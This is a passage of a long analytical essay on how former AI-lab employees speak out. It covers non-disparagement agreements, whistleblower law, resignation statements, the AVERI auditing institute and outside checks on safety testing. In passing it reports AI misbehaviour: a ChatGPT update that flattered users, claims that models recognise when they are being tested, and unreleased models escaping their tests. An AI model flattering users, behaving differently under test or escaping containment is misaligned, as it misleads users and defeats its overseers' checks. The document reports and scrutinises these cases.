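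The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported being released when it appeared. The post inferred that OpenAI had probably not emailed everyone. Piper, who had spoken privately to many former employees, disagreed in the comments. Everyone she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received an email, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not reliably hear from OpenAI, but it released them if they asked. Her evidence is better than the public count, because anyone still under the secrecy term could have told her in confidence but could not have posted about it.

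In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Piper wrote that Sutskever had one and that Anthropic's leaders, many of whom came from OpenAI, probably did too. Hilton guessed that the exception covered the group who left to found Anthropic and a few other senior people. If they are right, the clause stayed in force for some of the people whose opinions of OpenAI would interest the public most.

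OpenAI took longer to change its rules on share sales. In late May a former employee asked the company whether it would exclude people from a sale under any circumstances, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). OpenAI told CNBC on 10 June that it had always offered eligible former employees the same price, regardless of what they signed. That may well be true, because a company can threaten to exclude somebody and never do it. But former employees had less access to the sales than current staff. In at least two earlier sales, they could sell no more than $2 million of equity while current staff could sell $10 million, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported, and they typically had to wait months longer to sell. Later in June OpenAI changed its policy to let both groups take part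 equally. Fortune (2024) adds that earlier sales had penalised people who joined competitors, which would have affected safety researchers who moved to Anthropic.

None of this changed the confidentiality agreement that every employee had signed on joining. Under the General Release, that agreement would "remain in full force and effect". From June 2024 most former employees could therefore write that OpenAI's leaders were reckless, but not describe the internal events, such as meetings, that had led them to think so.

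### Anthropic's agreements

The OpenAI story led people to ask what other labs made their staff sign. In mid-2024 a LessWrong user claimed, citing private information, that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the site that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, that anyone who had signed them could now say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

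McCandlish also regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. At least one, which Nanda signed when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there, clearly required both sides to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. Nanda published the relevant clauses in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. OpenAI's wording mentions only the terms. When people pressed him, McCandlish explained that he was not denying that Anthropic had used secret agreements, only saying that everybody was now free to talk about them.

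Nanda's terms were much milder than OpenAI's in other respects. He was offered cash for signing and had no equity to lose, so if he had refused, he would have missed out only on the payment. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him and negotiate changes. The agreement expressly allowed him to report crimes to the police, report breaches to regulators and make disclosures protected by British employment law. Anthropic does not seem to have offered such agreements to everyone who left. Another employee, who left in June 2023, said they never received one.

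The non-disparagement clause in Nanda's agreement was mutual, binding "each party", but Anthropic released him from it when he asked. OpenAI's general release of former staff excluded mutual agreements. Once released, Nanda said mostly good things about Anthropic, although he worried about its willingness to speed up the race between labs. He also admitted that when he signed, he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning down the payment.

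The evidence about Google is very thin. One former OpenAI employee said in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that their agreement with Alphabet, Google's parent company, had a time-limited ban on soliciting, which they considered far more normal.

### The Right to Warn letter

The Right to Warn letter, which Kokotajlo signed as well as Saunders, appeared on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat. Press coverage, such as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, concentrated on the accusation that OpenAI was racing recklessly towards AGI. The letter itself asked every advanced AI company to commit to four principles:

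1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let them raise concerns about risk with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
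4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

By June 2024, the first principle was the easiest for OpenAI to meet. The company had already dropped its standard non-disparagement clause, and later that month it gave former employees equal access to its share sales. Anthropic's promise not to enforce old agreements against people who raise safety concerns also meets much of the principle.

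Anthropic also had part of the second principle in place. Staff could report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, through an anonymous outside platform that remained accessible after they left. The reports went to the officer in charge of the policy, then McCandlish, or to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. A commenter on LessWrong asked for the option of reporting to a board member outside the family, and an Anthropic employee agreed to suggest it to the company. The letter's principle also included reports to regulators and independent experts, and it covered risks in general, while Anthropic's process covered only breaches of one policy.

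The fourth principle is the only one that would override a confidentiality agreement, and neither company announced anything close to it in mid-2024. Companies have real reasons to hesitate, since employees can be wrong about whether the internal process has failed, and nobody can take back a dangerous detail once it is published. Barnes mentioned a more modest alternative, in which a lab would mark specific public promises, such as a commitment to pause at a certain capability level, and employees could anonymously attach public corrections to them.

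### Whether the law protects publishing

Whistleblower laws usually protect only reports made to particular recipients. A former employee who tells a regulator about a cancelled safety test may therefore be protected, while one who describes it in a newsletter in the same words may not be. The Right to Warn letter also objected that ordinary protections focus on illegal conduct, when many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated.

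The General Release made the same distinction. It let people give information to any state or federal agency and take part in investigations. It had no similar exception for speaking to journalists or the public, apart from limited ones for matters such as sexual harassment and employees' legal right to organise.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would address the letter's second complaint. It covers failures to respond to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. Former employees get the same protection as current ones, and no contract can waive it. The bill protects disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with the authority to act, but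 it does not mention publication.

For example, had the bill been law in September 2024, it would have protected Saunders for claiming to a Senate subcommittee that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4, but not for making the same claim in an essay. Its remedies also suit people who still have jobs to lose, since they include reinstatement and double back pay. Someone who had already resigned could claim compensation, and the ban on retaliation extends to "post-employment" conditions, which might cover a threat to exclude them from a share sale.

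Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. MeriTalk reported plans for a companion bill in the House. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 organisations later wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee in charge of Grassley's bill. But in late June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed referral to that committee as the bill's latest step. Only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it.

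California has passed a law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a definition that fits safety staff well. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Like the federal bill, SB 53 protects reporting but not publishing, and it does not expressly include former employees.

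In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements, citing an SEC rule that forbids companies to impede people from contacting the agency about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The complaint alleged, among other things, that OpenAI made employees give up the financial rewards that US law offers to whistleblowers. The General Release lends this some support. It lets people give information to agencies but requires them to waive "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursues a claim on their behalf. It is debatable whether that wording covers a reward paid by the SEC itself, but a departing employee with a week to sign might well have assumed it did. The SEC rule protects communication with the SEC but gives no right to publish.

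European law protects people who publish, under certain conditions. The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act, and the directive covers people whose employment has ended. They may go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation or achieve little. These rules resemble the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, except that the person must be disclosing a breach of the law, not just a risk. The directive would help somebody who tested models at a lab's office in Paris or Dublin much more than the former OpenAI employees who signed their exit papers under Californian law.

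## Resignation statements and policy writing from the AGI Readiness team

Few resignation statements contain facts that a reader could check. Staff tend to publish them within days of leaving, and former colleagues will read them first, possibly followed by company lawyers. Staff can safely give their job title, length of service and leaving date. The events that led them to resign are usually confidential, so most explain their decision only with a conclusion, such as a loss of trust in the company's leaders.

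Readers have little basis for judging conclusions stated without evidence, especially when two insiders disagree. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Three days later Jan Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The two men had led the same team, and neither gave outsiders much reason to believe him over the other, apart from one remark by Leike about computing power.

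### Leike's thread and the missing computing power

Leike posted his thread on X the day after his last day at work. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" in recent months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", meaning computing power (CNN, 2024). He gave no figures and did not name anyone who had refused his team resources.

OpenAI had publicly promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power, which gave reporters a specific figure to ask about. Without it, the complaint might have meant very little, since most AI researchers would like more chips. Four days after the thread, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work.

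Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI reviewed its allocation of computing power every quarter and gave Superalignment far less than the promised share. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team of about 25 people published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had prevented more ambitious work.

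The promise was vague. OpenAI had pledged the 20% "over the next four years", and one source told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate it. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units every year, or 5 units a year for four years. OpenAI could also have provided 1 or 2 units a year at first and nearly all the rest in the fourth year.

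According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later found that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the original 100 units, it is less than half of what the 5-unit reading required. Only the third reading would put OpenAI on schedule, and the company dissolved the team ten months into the four years, long before the large final allocation would have been due. If the New Yorker's figure is instead a share of a later and larger total, the team received somewhat more than 1 to 2 of the original units.

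The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five told Kahn that it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. This fits Leike's reference to recent months. One said the shortage had existed from the start. If that is right, the board crisis is a less convincing explanation, and OpenAI failed to keep its promise for longer. All the sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or vested equity. They may have discussed the problem with one another, so their accounts may not be independent. OODA Loop relays a similar account from a member of the team, who may have been one of Kahn's sources.

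OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI must "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". The approach they described put much more weight on testing models under development than on working out in theory how to make later, more powerful ones safe. In the passages Kahn quotes, they did not deny the shortage. The approach also supports Leike's claim that he and the leadership disagreed about priorities, since his team existed to work on the later models.

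Leike had apparently criticised the company in similar terms in private. An unofficial summary of the New Yorker article, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, quotes a letter in which he told the board that OpenAI was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else". If the quotation is accurate, his public thread was hardly milder than the letter. He seems to have made most of his opinion public, but very little of the evidence behind it.

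### Brundage's account of publication review and readiness

Miles Brundage's October 2024 essay is much longer and friendlier than Leike's thread. He posted it two days before his job ended, and he thanked 29 people, including Altman and Jason Kwon, for comments on earlier drafts. An author who shows the chief executive a draft is unlikely to surprise him in print, which is a reason to read the essay's more reassuring passages with caution.

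Brundage gave three reasons for leaving OpenAI. He wanted to be less biased, he had already told its executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do, and he wanted more freedom to publish. The third reason concerns publication review, the process by which a lab approves what its staff may publish. Publishing was difficult partly because OpenAI had a high profile and people checked its publications from many angles.

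Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies on what its researchers could publish, and he partly defended them. He had not always agreed with the company's position, but he thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits. Those limits had "become too much" for him. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, took this to mean that OpenAI had increasingly restricted his research. That is plausible, but the essay does not quite support it, because unchanged rules would also have become more frustrating if Brundage had wanted to write about more sensitive subjects.

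Brundage gave no example of a paper that OpenAI had delayed, changed or blocked, and probably could not have done so without describing confidential discussions. Readers learned that review had pushed out a senior researcher who accepted the need for it, but not which subjects had caused trouble. One public incident gives some idea of what those subjects might have been. As Meyer points out, Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Toner was not an employee, so this was not a case of publication review. But if a director's academic paper could annoy the chief executive, an employee might well have expected trouble over a similar one.

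The essay's most quoted claim is that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world is not ready either. This is less alarming in context, because Brundage defined readiness as the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and for people's benefit, a standard that hardly any company could claim to meet in full. He also distinguished being ready now from being on course to be ready in time. Being on course depended on safety culture, regulation and how difficult safety turned out to be, and he did not predict the result.

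Brundage wrote that no lab was ready, and that OpenAI's own leaders would not find this statement controversial. Even a well-informed outsider could not have made the second claim, which is some evidence of what executives believed, and Altman had seen the draft. Brundage also wrote that he had told the executives and the board what the gaps were. He did not publish the list of gaps, which would have interested the public far more than the general verdict.

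He admitted that leaving would cut off his access to some information about the most advanced systems. He thought public information was enough to justify urgent action, and that people would take him more seriously once he was outside the industry because they could not dismiss his warnings as hype. The trade-off was reasonable for giving a general warning, but worse for finding out whether a particular lab was keeping its promises, which became the subject of his next project.

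An OpenAI spokesperson told Meyer that the company was confident Brundage would raise the quality of policymaking and was "excited to learn from his work." Meyer suggested another motive for leaving that Brundage had not mentioned. Brundage's job had shrunk over the years, from developing safety tests and studying current AI policy to thinking only about AGI, while OpenAI hired experienced political figures to run other areas. Losing the economics researchers to Ronnie Chatterji may have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer, and the suggestion is speculation, but it shows that a long and apparently frank essay can leave much unclear about its author's reasons.

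### Campbell's message and the rest of the team

Brundage's essay and Rosie Campbell's later testimony identify three members of the AGI Readiness team. Brundage led it, Pamela Mishkin ran its economic research, and Campbell worked on policy. Brundage also thanked Steven Adler and David Robinson, among 29 people, for commenting on a draft, but this does not show that they were on the team. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell testified that the team studied the risks of AGI and ways to reduce them, and worried especially about a few companies controlling too much of the technology.

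Mishkin's group moved to a new manager inside OpenAI, so the company's review process would still have applied to its papers. The first place to look for independent economic writing from the team is Brundage's essay. In it, he suggested that within years AI might produce enough growth to let people retire early in comfort, after a difficult period in which it took over work that people can do remotely. He asked how a tax on robots would compare with one on computing power, but did not answer the question. An outside economist could have written all of this, since it used no internal data on how people work with OpenAI's products.

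Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety rules for its API, the service through which other companies build products on its models. She later worked on tests for dangerous abilities, on rules for AI agents that act on a user's behalf, and on whether AI systems might one day be sentient. In her farewell message, she credited the company with supporting this slightly odd kind of research. But she also said she was unsettled by some changes over the previous year and sorry to have lost so many of the people who had shaped the company's culture.

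She did not say what the changes were. She had first posted the message on OpenAI's internal Slack, where colleagues probably knew what she meant, but outsiders who read it later had to guess. When she testified in court in May 2026, she mentioned the company's shift from research towards commercial products, and new board members who lacked their predecessors' experience in safety.

Most of the rest of Campbell's statement was advice to her colleagues. She reminded them that OpenAI's mission was not simply to build AGI, urged them to say true things even when inconvenient, and asked them to consider that the company's current approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems it expected within the decade. Leike had ended his thread in much the same way six months earlier, telling employees to act with "gravitas". Campbell used the same word, but neither of them explained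 which decisions had lacked it.

The main claims of 2024 fall under the four kinds of content as follows:

| Claim | Kind | What a reader would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Leike: Superalignment was short of computing power | Specific fact, without figures | OpenAI's quarterly allocations |
| Leike: products had taken priority over safety | Judgement | Examples of the choices he had in mind |
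| Brundage: limits on publication had become too much for him | Judgement, based on working knowledge | Drafts and the reviewers' comments |
| Brundage: no frontier lab is ready for AGI | Judgement | An agreed standard of readiness |
| Brundage: OpenAI's leaders would not dispute this | Confirmation | Statements from the leaders |
| Campbell: she could see no place at OpenAI for her kind of research | Judgement | The posts open to her team |

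These authors knew a lot from their work at OpenAI, but almost none of it appears in what they wrote. Brundage, whose teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming, probably knew what outside testers had asked to see and what they had been unable to check, but his essay includes none of this.

### AVERI and the case for outside auditors

Brundage drew on this experience more in his policy ideas than in his account of leaving. In the October 2024 essay he argued that labs cut corners partly because they cannot reliably verify one another's safety. Each suspects that its rivals will skimp on safety to get ahead, or will change their minds later. A company that tries to prove it is being careful may also reveal valuable secrets or information that others could misuse.

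The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that Brundage co-founded in 2025 and launched in January 2026, aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines auditing as a process in which a third party rigorously verifies developers' safety and security claims and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards.

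The dispute over Superalignment's computing power shows what this would involve. OpenAI had made a public claim about safety, but the records needed to check it were private. An auditor would first have asked the company to define the 20%, which apparently nobody inside had got it to do. The auditor could then have compared that definition with the quarterly allocations and published the result. The public would have learned whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, and no employee would have had to resign, breach a contract or speak anonymously to a reporter.

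AVERI launched together with *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by Brundage and co-authors from dozens of organisations. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, the levels run from limited to very high, and auditors get more access and assess more comprehensively as the level rises. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that audits continue as risks change and that auditors be independent and expert.

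Brundage has traced the main idea to his time at OpenAI. One of the things he learned there, he said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief debuts new institute called AVERI*, was that AI companies "kind of write their own rules." He added that nobody forced them to work with outside experts. This was a little blunter than in 2024, when he took care to say that his remarks about neglected safety were not specifically about OpenAI. But it was always public knowledge that audits were not compulsory. Auditors already check companies' accounts, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on lessons from assessment in other fields. An outsider could easily have proposed the same for AI, and many of the paper's co-authors worked elsewhere.

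Inside experience probably mattered more to AVERI's proposal to audit whole organisations. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed why auditors should shift their attention from individual models to the companies that build them. Outsiders naturally begin with released models, because those are the part of a lab they can test. Brundage had spent six years watching how much depended on the staff, and had written in 2024 that culture matters so much at a frontier lab because regulation settles few of its decisions. The accidents of July 2026 made the argument easier to see from outside, because the models that escaped from tests were unreleased and testing only the models on sale could not have prevented it.

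The assurance levels fall somewhere in between. Anybody could suggest that deeper access should earn greater confidence, but only someone who has worked in a lab would know which documents exist, who keeps them and which ones the company would fight hardest to protect. If *Frontier AI Auditing* is useful to auditors, this knowledge will be one reason, although readers cannot tell which details came from Brundage rather than his co-authors.

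AVERI's funding rules address a worry Brundage had about OpenAI's offer of support when he left. The company had assured him that it would not review his work before publication, but he thought accepting might still compromise his independence. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), AVERI accepted API credits, which pay for the use of a lab's models, but no cash from frontier developers. This policy is sensible, but devising it took little or no inside knowledge, and credits also have monetary value.

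By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would pay 14 staff for two years. AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* lists donors including Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. Brundage expects insurers and the labs themselves to create demand for audits even where the law does not require them. A donor in the underwriting business might therefore profit if AVERI succeeds. Labs might also profit from lenient audits, a danger that *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses in an appendix on what can go wrong when a company pays its own auditor.

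Some of Brundage's earlier proposals drew little on his time at OpenAI. In October 2024 he wanted Congress to robustly fund the US AI Safety Institute, so that the government could think clearly about AI policy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is supposed to know where advanced chips go after export. Any policy researcher who looked at the agencies' staffing could have made the case. More recently he has discussed the weaknesses of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both public texts.

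A lab can keep an auditor's evidence out of print too, as Anthropic did with METR's. But unlike former employees, auditors can negotiate before they see anything, as METR did over its right to disclose the redactions. They can also return the following year with up-to-date access, whereas Brundage's knowledge of OpenAI has been going out of date since October 2024.

### The resignations of 2026

Three statements from 2026 can be compared with those of 2024. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February after two years and explained why in a guest essay for the New York Times about advertising in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their health, relationships and careers, and she called the result an unprecedented "archive of human candor". According to Barrett's summary, she argued that an advertising business built on this archive would give OpenAI reasons to influence users in ways that nobody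 yet knows how to understand or prevent.

Hitzig was more specific than Leike or Campbell about the decision she objected to. She probably did not reveal more than they did, because the press had already reported OpenAI's interest in advertising, and an outsider could have made the comparison with Facebook that gave her essay its title. The closest she came to inside information was a warning that OpenAI "may already" be weakening its principles to keep people using ChatGPT for longer, which is a suspicion rather than a report. OpenAI did not respond to Barrett's request for comment.

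OpenAI did dispute another story that week, a Wall Street Journal report that it had dismissed a senior safety executive after she opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. Outsiders could not tell which account was true. Someone who resigns and publishes an essay at least avoids giving the company an opening to offer a competing explanation of why they left.

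Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in the same week. He had worked there since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research team since early 2025. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, and developed defences against the use of AI for bioterrorism. He had also written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

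Sharma could have told the public more than almost anyone about whether such defences work. Instead he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. Gizmodo found that he did not name the others, and that a footnote referred readers to a book on a philosophy called CosmoErotic Humanism. He also wrote that it was hard to ensure that principles governed actions. This may have been a serious criticism of Anthropic, but he gave no example. His letter revealed less about his employer than any of the 2024 statements did.

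Jacob Coxon was more direct in his thread of 8 September, accusing both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that could improve itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but believed that they must get there first because nobody else would behave responsibly. He added that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but moderate their language for the press. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces this last passage.

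These are mostly judgements. People had long wondered whether talk of extinction was a form of marketing, and Coxon's claim about private fears confirmed that people at the labs meant it. Such fears were already partly public. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

When Axios asked whether Anthropic had compromised safety to keep ahead of competitors, Coxon said he had not seen it do so, but worried about what the pressure to race would lead to (*Scoop*, 2026). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the labs' safety work inadequate, never fake. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he may not have been in a position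 to notice safety compromises. Even so, his admission favours the company he is criticising, which makes the rest of his account easier to trust. His account is also more credible because he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have started to vest, although he still holds equity in OpenAI.

He also told Axios that models now recognize when people are testing them, and called this a daily fact of working with them. People who follow the field had already seen this confirmed. He did not name a model or describe a test.

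Coxon's thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints at length in Turkish, called for American labs to agree on a pace of development, which he thought more feasible after the attack on Hugging Face. It also mentioned a possible temporary ban on making models more capable, which would have significant drawbacks but might be necessary to prevent a global race. Forlini's (2026) complaint that Coxon failed to answer the most essential question, what people should do, is therefore not entirely fair. But Coxon did not explain who would enforce the ban or how, and his proposal did not depend on his time at either company.

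Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic made some of the most informative statements that week. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. He put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks added that concern increased with seniority, and that current methods could only "nudge" models towards better behaviour. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Hubinger's remark about the plan is closer to a specific fact than anything in the thread, and he was in a better position to know. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to PBS's questions about Coxon.

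On the whole, the statements of 2026 were no more specific than those of 2024. Hitzig named a particular decision, but that decision was public. Contracts cannot fully explain the vagueness, because Sharma's letter was less specific than a confidentiality agreement would have allowed. A resignation statement also has to be short and quotable, which is easier with a broad moral warning than with a description of how a safety test works.

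Specific evidence does not seem to attract readers either. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's thread and about 1 million for Sharma's letter in its first 48 hours, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right, because opposition to data centres had turned much of the public against the industry by September. He also describes how repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true, and warns that Coxon's larger audience does not make him more credible than those who came before him. Leike reached far fewer people, but his complaint about computing power gave reporters something to investigate.

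## Newsletters and opinion articles that test companies' safety claims

Former employees can also investigate companies' safety claims themselves. A former tester knows how the tests work and has a good idea of which questions the company would find awkward. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover know-how, so a tester who leaves OpenAI can't publish a guide to how the team ran its tests. But anyone may point out that a company's safety report omits an important test, and a former tester is more likely to notice the omission.

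Steven Adler tests companies' safety claims in his newsletter, Clear-Eyed AI. He led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and also led the company's testing of models for dangerous abilities. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he writes that his testers checked, for example, whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code or persuade them to vote a certain way.

Some issues of Adler's newsletter draw little on his experience inside a lab. In July 2025 he examined the claim that more than 1,000 state AI bills threatened innovation and found that 40% of them barely mention AI, which anyone could have checked by reading the bills. But in April 2025 he had argued that labs should monitor how they use their own models internally, because those models help secure the systems they run on. That concern is more likely to occur to someone who has worked inside a lab. It looked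 much more urgent in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped from their tests.

### Whether labs test specially trained versions

A strict test of whether a model could help to design a bioweapon starts by giving a copy of the model extra training on that task, known as task-specific fine-tuning. The original model will probably refuse to help, and even if testers remove its tendency to refuse, it may do badly because nobody has trained it for that kind of work. The fine-tuned copy's results are therefore a better guide to what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

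In a hypothetical example, a lab treats a score of 60% on some test as dangerous. Its ordinary model scores 40% and seems to pass easily, but a copy scores 65% after some weeks of special training. If the lab never trains that copy, it will report a wide safety margin in good faith, even though the margin does not exist.

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler compared what the leading labs had promised about these versions with what their published reports contained. He found that only OpenAI had committed to testing them. He called that commitment "truly laudable and great", but wrote that "it is not clear that OpenAI is in fact following through". He thought every leading lab should do this testing, and suggested intermediate improvements for labs unwilling or unable to do it.

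The phrase "not clear" is careful, because a safety report that omits a test does not prove that nobody ran it. Adler had led this area of testing and presumably knew what OpenAI had done, at least until he left in late 2024. He could not easily say what he knew without disclosing something confidential, so he relied on the public reports, as an outsider would have to. Readers can check his comparison, but they can't tell whether he was simply unsure or was hinting at something he had learned in his job.

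Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in the comments that in 2022, when his team was starting this kind of testing, he had told colleagues it would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. He remembered everyone agreeing that they would of course get to fine-tuning, and would use weaker methods in the meantime. Readers could not have learned this from the public reports. Almost three years later, he was surprised and a bit sad that fine-tuning was still not the norm.

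A weak test can be worse than none because a model that passes it looks safe. Kokotajlo was recalling informal conversations, and "everyone" is probably an exaggeration, but his comment might change how one reads a lab's later safety reports, because it suggests that the people who started the work saw the weaker tests as a stopgap. An outsider could have argued, as Adler did, that the tests were too weak, without knowing that their designers had thought so too.

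Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist when it is released. Outside developers keep building scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, and this can matter as much as training. Someone who appears to be Adler accepted the point in a reply, but added that companies sometimes have field-specific versions internally and "don't seem to be testing these anyway". This is closer to inside information than the complaint about missing reports, but nobody can follow it up because the reply doesn't name a company or model.

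*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's original rules for handling dangerous abilities, raised this objection earlier. It warned that no small team, however skilled, could find everything that internet users would find after a release, and concluded that a lab should set its danger thresholds low enough to allow for this. Fine-tuning narrows the gap between the test and the real world, so a lab can make a smaller allowance, but it would still need some.

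OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. The new version still had thresholds, called High and Critical, that trigger a response when a model reaches them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, says the document "isn't much of a commitment" and contains hardly anything about the tests themselves. If so, anyone who wanted to know what OpenAI tested had to look in its system cards, where Adler had struggled to find evidence that the company was keeping its earlier promise.

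Later that year, good evidence emerged that OpenAI had done the stricter testing at least once. METR (2025) reviewed the company's attempt to find out whether a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b past the framework's danger thresholds. METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions about catastrophic risk that would improve or add to the tests and that its staff could carry out within 14 business days using data they could obtain.

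But gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, which OpenAI cannot recall after release, so testing a maliciously trained version was the obvious precaution. Making such a version of a closed model is harder, because an attacker would first have to steal the model or misuse the company's fine-tuning service, if it sells one, although William Saunders's testimony about the security holes around GPT-4 suggests that theft was not always as hard as it should have been. METR's review therefore answers Adler's question for one model, but not for the closed models that most people use.

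### Testing ChatGPT for flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Adler told Fortune (2025) that the updated model's behaviour went against OpenAI's stated goals for it.

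OpenAI had said publicly that it did not want its model to flatter people, but it had not measured whether the model did. Adler, who used to run tests, agreed that it should have. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, which appeared six days after the company's explanation, he also asked what such a test would have found and whether the model's replacement was any better. He then tested ChatGPT himself.

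People outside a lab can run a basic sycophancy test. The tester asks the model the same question twice, once as a user who holds one opinion and once as a user who holds the opposite, and counts how often the answer changes to match the user's opinion. If this happens in 70 of 100 such pairs, the model's answers mostly follow the user's opinion. Adler later wrote in a New York Times article, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that a company could check for sycophancy with less than $10 worth of computing power.

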